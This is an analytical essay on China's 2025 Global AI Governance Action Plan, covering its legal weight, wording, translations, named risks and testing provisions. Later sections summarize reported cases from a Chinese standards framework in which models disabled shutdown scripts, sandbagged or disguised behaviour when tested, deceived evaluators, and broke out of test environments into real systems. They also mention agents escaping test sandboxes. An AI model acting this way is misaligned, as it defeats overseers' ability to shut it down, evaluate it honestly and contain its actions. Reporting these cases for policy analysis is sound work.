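# Risk, safety and restraint in China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan

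## What the action plan is and how binding its words are

The Global AI Governance Action Plan is a 13-point Chinese proposal for how the world should develop and govern artificial intelligence (AI). The World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai that also serves as a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, published it on 26 July 2025. Most points concern development: more data centres, better data, shared software, wider use of AI in industry and public services, and help for poorer countries. Point 10 deals with AI safety, and seven others mention risk in passing.

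Nothing in the plan's 13 points would stop anyone from building or releasing an AI system, however dangerous. The Chinese government may reject such limits, or a conference declaration may just have been the wrong place for them. Which explanation is more plausible depends partly on what kind of document the plan is and how strongly its drafters worded it.

### Origin and legal status

Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in Shanghai, and the Chinese government proposed a new international organization for AI cooperation the same day. The plan contains practical steps for carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative), according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) notice *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). The 2023 Initiative was a statement of principles from President Xi Jinping in October 2023. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision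 for global AI governance* (2026) likewise treats the 2023 text as the source of norms and the 2025 text as the source of practical cooperation.

Three days earlier, on 23 July, the Trump administration had released its own AI Action Plan. It contains over 100 policy directives to federal agencies, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). Those agencies take orders from the president, whereas the Chinese plan opens with a call to "all parties", most of whom Beijing has no authority over.

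Who wrote the plan is less clear than who announced it. The official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), credits publication to the conference, and the drafters write as "we" without identifying themselves. Some commentators describe the plan as an international effort. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), an opinion piece for the state newspaper China Daily, credits China and unnamed "global partners". *Toward a Shared Future* (Biegon, 2025), a report for the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, refers to the plan's "adoption" with "extensive international participation". But neither the Chinese nor the English text names a partner or records a vote. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, lists the plan among the documents that China released in 2025, which is the safer description.

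Unlike two Chinese AI plans from 2026, the 2025 plan names no ministry that an outsider could ask about its progress. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, and other departments put their names to an action plan on AI cooperation at the 2026 conference. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that a separate plan on AI ethics was released under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

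On 30 July 2025 Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, sent the plan to the Secretary-General and asked him to circulate it to the General Assembly. The UN issued Fu's letter and the plan together as document A/79/980. The letter, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (Fu, 2025), presented the plan as further follow-up to the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Circulation puts a text on the record and makes it easy for delegations to cite, but it does not amount to endorsement, since the Assembly did not vote on the plan.

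The action plan has no legal force. Unlike a treaty, it has no signatories, and it sets no deadlines, reporting duties or penalties. Any government, including China's, could do nothing about all 13 points without breaking an obligation.

Chinese officials include dated targets and powers to stop projects in some texts written for their own bureaucracy. Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm briefing, covers two domestic texts from August 2025. The guideline for the "AI Plus" programme of AI adoption calls for new-generation smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A set of draft ethics rules would give review committees 30 days to decide on an AI project, require them to review approved projects roughly every year, and let them suspend or terminate a project if significant ethical risks arise. The Shanghai text has neither dated targets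 nor powers to stop projects, probably at least in part because of the kind of text it is.

### Six principles and 13 points

The opening paragraphs contain six principles: AI for good, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. Development comes before safety in the list, and the commentary in China Daily (2025) places development at the centre of the six. The order may not mean much, and the 13 points that follow are a better guide to the balance between the two.

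| Point | Subject | What the drafters call for | Bearing on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opportunities | Faster digital infrastructure, worldwide adoption of AI | None |
| 2 | Innovation | Bold experiments, joint research platforms, fewer technology barriers | None |
| 3 | Industry | AI in manufacturing, health care, farming, transport and cities | None |
| 4 | Infrastructure | Clean power, data centres, computing power, support for developing countries | None |
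| 5 | Open ecosystem | Cross-border open-source communities, shared documentation | Some: safety guidelines for those communities |
| 6 | Data | Shared high-quality data sets, lawful data flows | Some: privacy, data security, bias |
| 7 | Energy | Efficiency standards, low-power chips | Environmental only |
| 8 | Standards | Dialogue among national and international standards bodies | Some: security and ethics standards |
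| 9 | Public sector | Governments as early users of reliable AI | Some: regular safety assessment |
| 10 | AI safety | Risk assessment, testing, tiered management, emergency response, traceability | Main subject |
| 11 | UN compact | The UN as main channel, a scientific panel, a global dialogue | Some: discussion of safe development |
| 12 | Capacity building | Laboratories, training and data sets for developing countries | Some: mutual recognition of safety assessments |
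| 13 | Participation | Exchanges among companies, think tanks and forums | Some: safety cooperation between companies |

Safety is a minor but not negligible subject in the plan. Point 10, which covers safety, has six sentences in the English version, and each begins with "we need to", a phrase that appears 26 times in the whole text.

### Frontier models and three kinds of restraint

The debate over limits on AI mostly concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines these as parameters that represent the strength of connections between nodes in a neural network. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly as the model processes examples.

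Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as one addition or one multiplication. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. Regulators are interested in compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone tests it.

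A model has open weights if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download, run and modify. Publishing them makes misuse harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, or tends to. In red-teaming, for instance, testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave. At least 12 companies now have frameworks describing the tests and safeguards they intend to apply as their models grow more capable, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But a test restrains a developer only if someone has decided in advance which results mean the developer must stop.

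Managing risk is different from a restraint provision, which is a rule that would stop or limit the building or release of an AI system. A capability cap bars anyone from building or releasing a system beyond a stated level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A compute limit sets the maximum compute for training, such as 10²⁶ FLOP per run. A pause condition is a stated event or test result that obliges developers to stop training or deployment. For example, if an evaluation showed a model copying itself onto outside computers, its developer would have to shut down the run.

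Some wording stops short of requiring restraint. Bengio and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit that triggers "specific risk management actions" when exceeded. The threshold is a pause condition only if the action is a halt. The action could equally be closer monitoring or another report, neither of which is a restraint.

Chinese policy on water use offers a good example of a hard limit. *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication* (Ang, 2023) describes a 2011 directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, that capped national water use at 670 billion cubic metres a year. Officials divided the total into quotas by region, industry and product. Compliance counted in their performance reviews, and violations brought punishment. A capability cap or compute limit for AI would need roughly the same parts, namely a number, people responsible for meeting it, and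 a consequence if they fail.

### Grading the verbs

In technical standards, "shall" marks a binding requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, as Miesner and Mattiuzzo explained in *KANBrief 2/15* (2015). By that convention, the action plan contains no requirements, because the official English text never uses "shall" or "must". It uses "should" twice, both times in Point 9, which concerns governments' own use of AI.

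Verbs weaker than "should" also vary in strength. One way to grade them is by what a government or company would have to do, or fail to do, before anyone could fairly accuse it of ignoring the sentence.

| Verb, weakest first | Example from the official English | What would count as ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | "We need to explore categorized and tiered management approaches" (Point 10) | Refusing to consider the idea |
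| Encourage | "We encourage AI enterprises from different countries to engage in dialogue and exchanges" (Point 13) | Almost nothing, since companies may decline |
| Promote | "We need to promote the development of an open-source compliance system" (Point 5) | Making no effort in that direction |
| Should, with a specific act | "assessment of the safety of the aforementioned AI systems should be conducted regularly" (Point 9) | Never carrying out an assessment |

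The last example is the firmest safety sentence in the plan because it has a definite act (assessment), a definite object (AI systems in public services such as health care, education and transport) and some idea of frequency. But "regularly" could mean every month or every five years, and the sentence sets no consequence for a bad result.

"We need to" is hard to place on this scale. It sounds strong, but the drafters use it with weak verbs as readily as with strong ones, so "we need to explore" commits nobody to more than exploring.

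Ang built a scale for Chinese policy language. She used 184 keywords to sort 4,923 central directives from 1978 to 2017 into grey (ambiguous about what officials may do), black (clear approval) and red (clear prohibition). The rest were neutral and mostly logistical. "Explore" (探索) counts as grey, "support" (支持) as black and "punish" (处罚) as red. On this scale the action plan mixes grey and black. Its Chinese text contains none of Ang's printed examples of red words.

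Keywords can mislead, though. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2025), including Ang, extended the scale to five grades in *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus*. They added one grade for clear mandates that leave the method flexible and another for mandates backed by pressure from above, and they told their coders never to grade by keyword alone. In the action plan, for example, keyword grading would misread "can" (可以). Ang lists it as a black word, a sign of permission, but its only use in the plan is to describe what AI might become.

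Soft wording is expected in a Chinese policy text on a new technology, so the absence of "must" from the plan is weak evidence about Beijing's attitude to limits. Ang found that 59% of directives on new industries, a group that includes AI, were grey and only 9% red. These percentages are rough because they rest on just 22 documents, all from before Beijing's 2021 crackdown on technology companies. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger collection, where flexible mandates dominate policy on digital transformation and on science and technology.

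Both studies also deal with orders from the central authorities to officials who can lose their jobs, whereas the action plan is not addressed to such officials. The stronger evidence that the plan does not bind anyone is that it lacks everything that made the water directive work, including the number and the punishments.

### The Chinese text and its translations

Most sentences in the Chinese text, which Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025) reprints from the state news agency Xinhua, have no subject and no equivalent of "we need to". They are strings of bare verbs such as "speed up", "improve", "promote" and "support". This is ordinary style for a Chinese plan, and translators have to supply the subject and mood. Point 4 has only "speed up" (加快), which the Foreign Ministry's English turns into an exhortation, "We need to speed up", and the China newsletter Sinocism into a promise, "We will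 speed up". The UN's Spanish version has "Tenemos que acelerar", or "we have to speed up". An argument based on "we will" or "we need to" therefore depends on a translator's choice.

The plan's Chinese text contains neither "must" (必须) nor "must not" (不得). "Should" (应) appears as a separate verb only once, in the sentence in Point 9 about public bodies leading the way in AI. The next sentence, on regular safety assessment, has no "should". The earlier one may carry over because the two sentences share a subject, but the firmest safety sentence in the English version is still slightly less firm in the Chinese. The plan has fewer words of obligation than the 2023 Initiative, which uses "should" repeatedly in the Chinese version posted as Shanghai Development and Reform Commission's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023). For example, states should respect other countries' sovereignty when they supply AI products,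 and major powers should be cautious about military AI.

Point 9 also differs slightly between the two languages. The English has "we need to strictly enforce" data and privacy protection, but the Chinese verb (遵守) means to comply, which describes public bodies following the rules themselves rather than a regulator imposing them on others.

A larger difficulty is the word anquan (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists distinguish the two. Bengio and colleagues define an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and as secure if it is resilient to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks. The plan's official translators chose between the two words case by case. They used "security" in Point 8, on standards, "safety" in the title of Point 10, and "security" again later in Point 10, where the subject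 is data.

Most of these choices are sensible, but other readings are possible. The Chinese wording of Point 8 could refer just as well to accidents or a system that escapes its operators' control as to hacking, though an English reader will probably picture standards against hackers. In Point 5, the ministry's translators wrote "technical safety guidelines" for open-source communities, while Sinocism wrote "technical security guidelines". Spanish doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because *seguridad* has the same double meaning. Only the surrounding words can show which sense the drafters intended, and Point 8 has few of them.

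The official English opens with a stronger claim than the Chinese. It calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity", where the Chinese has 也可以是, "can also be". Sinocism's translation keeps the qualification, with "can also serve as".

The translation from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre at Air University, may be a less independent check on the ministry's English than it appears. It has the same title as an English text credited to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so the two could share an origin. The Xinhua text, like the ministry's, has no "can". That makes the official English less of an outlier, but the Chinese characters are not in doubt.

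The difference affects how one reads the whole plan. *From innovation to deployment* (Wu, 2025), a commentary by a Fudan University scholar, takes the public-good language as central, with AI becoming infrastructure that governments, companies and citizens use on a large scale. The English text fully supports that reading, because if AI is already a public good, the main task is to spread it. The Chinese text allows that AI might not turn out to be a public good, which leaves more room for precaution. The UN document does not settle which wording takes precedence, because it lists both Chinese and English as original languages of the plan.

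## Frontier risks: which dangers the plan names

The action plan opens by warning that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", but it does not identify which risks are unprecedented. Most of the dangers it names, such as leaked personal data and biased algorithms, were familiar long before today's frontier models. The plan contains nothing about AI systems that escape human control, help someone make a weapon or deceive the people testing them.

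Ignorance is unlikely to explain this, because ten months before the plan came out, a committee under China's internet regulator had described a future in which AI competes with humans for control. The 2023 Initiative, on which the plan builds, also asks developers to keep AI under human control.

### The dangers in the text

The plan mentions data risks most often. Point 6 calls on all parties to safeguard personal privacy and data security, Point 9 repeats this for public services, and Point 10 extends it to how developers collect training data and generate models. The plan also names bias in Points 6 and 8, where it sets the unusually ambitious goal to "eliminate" bias rather than reduce it.

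Point 10 also calls for ways to trace AI services, in order to prevent "misuse and abuse". The plan doesn't specify who might misuse AI or how, so the phrase covers both a student who cheats in an exam and a group that wants to make nerve gas. UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025), a Chinese submission to a UN science and technology commission, reprints the plan alongside the 2023 Initiative and the Shanghai Declaration, which the World AI Conference issued in July 2024. Those two older texts are a little more specific because they also include 恶用 (malicious use), while the 2025 plan has only 误用 (wrong use) and 滥用 (abuse).

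The phrase "risks and threats" comes from the same point, in a sentence about sharing information and preparing for emergencies. The Chinese wording is narrower than the English: "threat information sharing" (威胁信息共享), an expression familiar from cybersecurity, where organizations exchange details of attacks. The phrase may therefore refer mainly to hacking, although the wording does not exclude other threats.

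The remaining dangers are varied. Point 6 deals with the diversity of human civilization, Point 7 with AI's use of energy and water, and Point 9 with respect for patents and software copyright. Points 11 and 12 address the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. Because this danger comes from having too little AI, the remedy is to build and share more of it.

### What a word search does not find

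The table shows the results of searching the plan for dangers prominent in debates about advanced AI. The official English text is from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and the Chinese text is from China's UN submission.

| Danger | Words searched for | Nearest wording in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "control", 失控 | "controllability", twice |
| Biological or chemical weapons | "weapon", "biological", "chemical", 武器, 生物, 化学 | "biodiversity" (生物多样性), once |
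| Deception by models | "deceive", "deception", 欺骗 | "transparency" of AI, in Point 10 |
| Catastrophe | "catastrophe", "catastrophic", 灾难 | "unprecedented risks", in the opening |
| Military use | "military", 军事 | None |
| Terrorism and organized crime | "terrorist", "criminal", 恐怖, 犯罪 | "misuse and abuse", in Point 10 |
| Disinformation | "disinformation", 虚假 | None |
| Job losses | "employment", 就业 | None |

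No sentence in the plan describes any of these dangers in other words. A search like this can miss such descriptions, but the plan is short enough to check by reading.

The plan also never uses "frontier" to describe a risk. The word appears once in the English version, in the first sentence, which calls AI "a new frontier in human development". The Chinese there means "new field", and the English version of the 2023 Initiative translates nearly the same phrase as "a new area". The usual Chinese word for the frontier of a technology, 前沿, also appears once, in Point 1, which encourages all parties to explore innovation at the frontier.

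The plan's omissions are significant only if comparable documents cover the missing topics, and several do. The 2023 Initiative and the 2024 Shanghai Declaration both cover terrorists, organized crime and disinformation. The Initiative also covers military AI, and the Declaration covers hacking and employment. The July 2025 plan mentions none of these topics. Brevity can't fully explain the omissions, because the Initiative is no longer than the plan.

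### "Human control" from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 Initiative deals with control in a single paragraph on managing risk. It calls for governments to set up testing based on risk levels and to manage AI by tier and category. It also calls for organizations that develop AI to make it more explainable and predictable, and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". These organizations should also build technology that others can review, monitor and trace.

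Point 10 of the action plan looks like an expanded version of that paragraph. It keeps testing, tiered management, explainability and traceability, and turns the earlier "rapid and effective response" into an emergency response mechanism, but it omits predictability and human control.

The Shanghai Declaration had already weakened the phrase a year before. It keeps people in charge only of using AI to guard against the risks of AI. The conference restored the original wording in 2026, in the text that Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) reproduces in full.

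| Text | Wording | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Initiative | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Organizations that research and develop AI |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision" | "We", when using AI to prevent AI risks |
| Action plan, July 2025 | "ensuring safety and controllability" | "All parties" |
| 2026 Chair's Statement, point 7 | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | "We" |

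The 2023 and 2026 phrases are identical in English, but the 2023 version is slightly stronger because it assigns the job to developers. The 2026 version assigns it to "we", and point 7 lists it alongside laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, which are mostly tasks for governments.

Point 8 of the 2026 Chair's Statement, the one addressed to companies, says "global leading AI enterprises" should "advance R&D with prudence", put the necessary guardrails on large language models and deploy frontier models safely. It is also the first place in these conference texts where "frontier" describes a danger. It warns that advances in frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. So although the point is next to the one on human control, it is mostly about cyberattacks.

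The phrase "global leading" may have been aimed at American companies. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But the phrase would also cover the best Chinese developers. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, according to the same report.

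The statement's request that companies show "prudence" is new, but it is not a restraint provision because it gives no level of ability, amount of compute or test result at which a prudent developer would stop. The 2023 Initiative applied the same idea to armed forces, asking major countries to be "prudent and responsible" about military AI. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 text mentions military use, but Chinese diplomats raise it elsewhere. In September 2026, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

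Point 9 covers AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks rather than just answering questions. Under the plan, agents should have defined decision-making authority, limits on behaviour, and mechanisms for tracing their actions and raising alerts. Point 10 again names terrorists, extremists and organized crime, along with "malicious use", and calls for global crisis mechanisms.

At the opening ceremony, Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Full text*), although he did not use the words "loss of control".

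Xi has kept using the phrase since. During his September visit to Washington, he said that AI must stay under human control, according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organization. Lee added that neither government agreed to slow anything down. Xi made the same appeal at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). As Xi uses the phrase, then, human control is compatible with developing AI at full speed.

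### Three risk lists for Chinese developers

Chinese technical bodies were much more explicit over the same period. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, publishes a guide called the AI Safety Governance Framework. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) directs the committee's work on the guide. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, describes the CAC as the most powerful of China's regulators of AI, data and the internet.

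Like the action plan, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) grew out of the 2023 Initiative, which it says it is meant to implement. In the framework, released on 9 September 2024, TC260 warned that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and that such a system might compete with humans for control. The Straits Times identifies this as the first explicit loss-of-control scenario from China. It appeared well before the drafters in Shanghai finished the action plan.

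Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, seven weeks after the plan. In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, Lin (2025) describes it as a significant upgrade that the government drafted with research organizations and leading companies. Version 2.0 adds to the earlier scenario a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, after which the system gathers resources, replicates and seeks power. It also adds a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary later published on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development.

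TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, goes further still. It sorts risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks arise when people or agents use the technology. Secondary risks (衍生, also translated as "derivative") are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

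The preface states that AI has already begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimize and recursively improve themselves. Recursive improvement means that each generation of AI helps to produce a better one, which can then do the same job faster. Version 1.0 made a weaker claim, about something that might happen one day. TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. It recommends attention and vigilance but does not predict that humans will lose control.

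Deception and resistance to shutdown come under inherent risks, in an entry on behaviour that departs from expectations. To finish a task, a model may take system permissions or outside resources without authorization and bypass its safeguards. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box gives three kinds of case:

- Some models, after a user told them to shut down, kept working by editing or disabling the shutdown script.
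- Some models recognized that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or disguised what they had done to get a more favourable result.
- In other cases, models trying to raise their test scores exploited weaknesses in the test environment, broke out of it and intruded into real outside systems.

TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and names no model or developer, so the box adds no new experimental evidence, but it does show which findings the committee considers credible enough to present to Chinese companies. The third kind of case resembles a July 2026 incident in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, though TC260 does not identify the incident.

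The cases also raise a difficulty for point 10 of the action plan, which relies on a "risk testing and evaluation system". A test is much less useful if the model can recognize it and behave differently. TC260 says that such behaviour casts doubt on the validity of safety evaluations, among other things. The action plan does not mention the problem.

Version 3.0 has a separate category for cyberattacks. One entry describes agents that begin with a legitimate task and form the intention to attack while pursuing it. TC260 thinks serious cases could cause large network incidents without warning. The section on principles also calls for research into shared norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) from AI.

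The list is so long that including a danger does not mean it is a priority. It also covers invented answers, poorly labelled training data, emotional dependence on robots, and export controls by "individual countries" that cut off supplies of chips. The same section that mentions catastrophic risks calls promoting innovation the first priority.

The additions to the list do indicate some of the committee's concerns. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, summarized the three versions in an interview in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said version 1.0 concentrated on inherent and application risks, and 2.0 added wider effects on employment and ethics. Version 3.0 turned to agents because AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and an agent's online actions can now affect the physical world.

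### Why a technical guide names what the plan omits

The simplest explanation is that the two documents have different readers. A company training a model needs to know that the model might disable its shutdown script. The action plan addresses governments, many of them in poorer countries that train no frontier models and mainly want access to computing power and skills.

Different institutions are probably involved too. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. It expected the CAC to stick to domestic regulation while the new Shanghai organization, WAICO, represented China and its partners abroad. On this account, the regulator handles detailed risk lists and leaves cooperation to the diplomats.

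This explains at most part of the omission, because the 2023 Initiative and the 2026 Chair's Statement are also diplomatic texts and both include human control. Premier Li Qiang, opening the July 2025 conference that issued the plan, said that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organization that works on AI safety. Beijing therefore probably didn't leave the idea out of the plan on principle.

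More likely, the drafters were turning principles into practical cooperation and had no joint project in mind for keeping AI under control. They could propose a shared laboratory or a common data set, but "keep AI under human control" is harder to turn into a joint project, and they may have judged that "controllability" was enough. This is a guess, because there is no public record of the drafting.

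The guide has less authority than a statement of government policy. Carnegie treats version 2.0 as a useful sign of how China's AI policy community thinks, and as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps regulations. Wen told CCTV that version 3.0 is guidance rather than mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A Chinese developer therefore has some reason to take the passage on deception seriously, but a foreign government cannot hold China to it, because the guide is not a promise to anyone.

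Version 3.0 is closer to the leadership's language than its predecessors were. TC260 repeats whole phrases from Xi's July speech, including his call for laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Xi also seems to have borrowed from TC260, since the "inherent and secondary risks" he asked his audience to take seriously are names of families in its classification. If he meant them in TC260's sense, they included loss of control, though he didn't use that term.

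Some other dangers missing from the plan also appear in Chinese documents with narrower audiences. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes that China's arms control white paper raised the risk of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and weapons uses, but did not cover AI's role in biological or nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the same newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and risks from combining AI with biology.

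It is less clear how seriously Chinese leaders take these dangers. According to the same issue of Concordia AI's newsletter that covered the white paper, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the government had not made up its mind about it.

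Domestic rules have begun to catch up with the guide. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over the agent's decisions. These provisions give "human control" a practical meaning, which none of the conference texts does.

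### Whether "controllability" already covers loss of control

A defender of the action plan could object that it does cover loss of control, only in different words. It lists "safety and controllability" (安全可控) among its six principles, and a system that has escaped human control is plainly not controllable.

Two sources from 2026 provide good evidence for this reading. In his speech that year, Xi placed the sentence about human control under the heading of making AI "secure and controllable", as though the first were part of the second. Similarly, TC260 says in a box on models that refuse to shut down that such behaviour challenges the "operational controllability" (操作可控性) of AI. Both Xi and the committee thus use "controllable" to cover the loss of human control, which the plan does not name.

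The 2023 Initiative suggests that "controllable" does not already cover human control. Its introduction calls for AI that is more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable, and a later paragraph calls for AI to always remain under human control, which would be largely redundant if "controllable" already meant that. The action plan repeats the four qualities almost word for word in Chinese but omits the call for human control.

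"Controllable" also has uses unrelated to AI systems seeking power. Point 4 of the 2026 Chair's Statement, for example, calls for data that are "manageable, controllable and traceable". Applied to AI, the word could mean that a company can correct errors in its product, or that a state can enforce its laws on a foreign supplier. Both are reasonable aims, but they have little to do with a model that resists being switched off.

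Chinese leaders would probably say, if asked, that "controllability" covers loss of control, but the plan's wording gives other governments very little to work with. The term appears only in the opening paragraphs, and none of the 13 points turns it into a task. Point 10 lists "interpretability, transparency, and safety" as qualities that research should improve, but omits controllability. A government could therefore carry out every safety measure in the plan without considering what to do if an AI system would not stop.

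## Safety testing: what would be tested and what would follow

The action plan relies mainly on testing to make AI safe. Points 9 and 10 cover risk assessment, testing and tiered management, and Point 12 adds platforms on which countries would recognize one another's safety assessments. Point 10 also calls for ways to trace AI services, which matter most when a test has missed a problem.

A testing rule works only if people know who tests what, when, and against which standard, and what happens to a system that fails. The table shows how fully the official English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs specifies these details.

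| Provision | Who tests | What | When | Standard | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and testing system (Point 10) | Not stated | AI in general | "Timely" | A "widely recognized" framework, yet to be established | "Targeted prevention and response measures" |
| Categorized and tiered management (Point 10) | Not stated | AI in general | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
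| Public-sector assessment (Point 9) | Not stated | AI in services such as health care, education and transport | "Regularly" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mutual recognition (Point 12) | Not stated, though leading AI countries would build the platforms | Safety assessments | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Traceability (Point 10) | Not stated | AI services | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

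The Global AI Governance Action Plan does not say who would do the testing. The closest it comes to stating a consequence is "targeted prevention and response measures", which could mean halting a release or adding a warning label.

The timing is almost as open. A "timely" assessment could come before or after release. A test before release can keep a dangerous model from the public. A later test can lead a company to withdraw an online service, but nobody can withdraw a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

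A text of this kind normally leaves technical detail to others, so its absence here is not a failing, and Point 8 names three international standards organizations that could supply it. That detail would fill the column on standards and perhaps the one on timing. Standards organizations can write test methods, but they could not fill the last column, because only a government or a company can stop a release.

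Point 9 would cover a hospital's diagnostic software, but not a frontier model that its developer has yet to sell to any public body. In practice it would be enforced through purchasing, since a health ministry can refuse to buy a system that fails. Chinese officials have supplied some of the detail that Point 9 lacks. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the Chinese state think tank CAICT, refers to guidelines on large models in government that call for centralized security management and systematic technical protection. For deployments in general, CAICT recommends testing the configuration, connected data and safeguards before a system goes live, then fixing any problems found.

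### Sorting systems into tiers

Tiered management means sorting AI systems by type and by how serious their risks are, so that regulators can apply stricter rules to the riskier systems. It is a restraint only if systems in the top tier are banned or need a licence, rather than just an extra report.

TC260 has worked out part of such a system for use inside China. Version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework introduced only the concept of grading AI systems, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Version 2.0 set out five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on a system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. TC260 kept these criteria in version 3.0 and asks for countermeasures that match the grade.

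Only the level of intelligence concerns what a model can do, so its grade depends heavily on how graders combine the three criteria. Suppose a company trains a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, but only 50 of its own engineers use it, for routine debugging. If the highest of the three scores decides the grade, the model goes into a top tier. If graders average the scores, the routine use and small number of users could put it in a middle tier, even though anyone who stole the weights would have a model that can still find and exploit flaws by itself.

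SESEC reported that TC260 was also inviting experts to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. The title suggests that the standard would focus on uses rather than the underlying models.

A five-level scale can look more exact than the evidence behind it. Grading is especially hard for rare and severe dangers. A grader would ideally multiply the harm from an event by its probability, but CAICT considers the probability of events such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons difficult to calculate. It also says that methods for identifying and testing AI risks are seriously inadequate in general, and that even familiar problems such as invented answers are hard to measure in a standard way.

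### How a test becomes a restraint

A safety test can't stop anything unless someone has named a danger, chosen a measurable ability that would contribute to it, set a threshold for that ability, and required a particular response when a model crosses it. The action plan calls for measurement, but it sets no thresholds, requires no response and, as its list of dangers shows, includes very little about what to measure.

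A Chinese framework with all four parts appeared at almost the same time. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework to coincide with the July 2025 conference, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The laboratory then applied it to existing models in a companion study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

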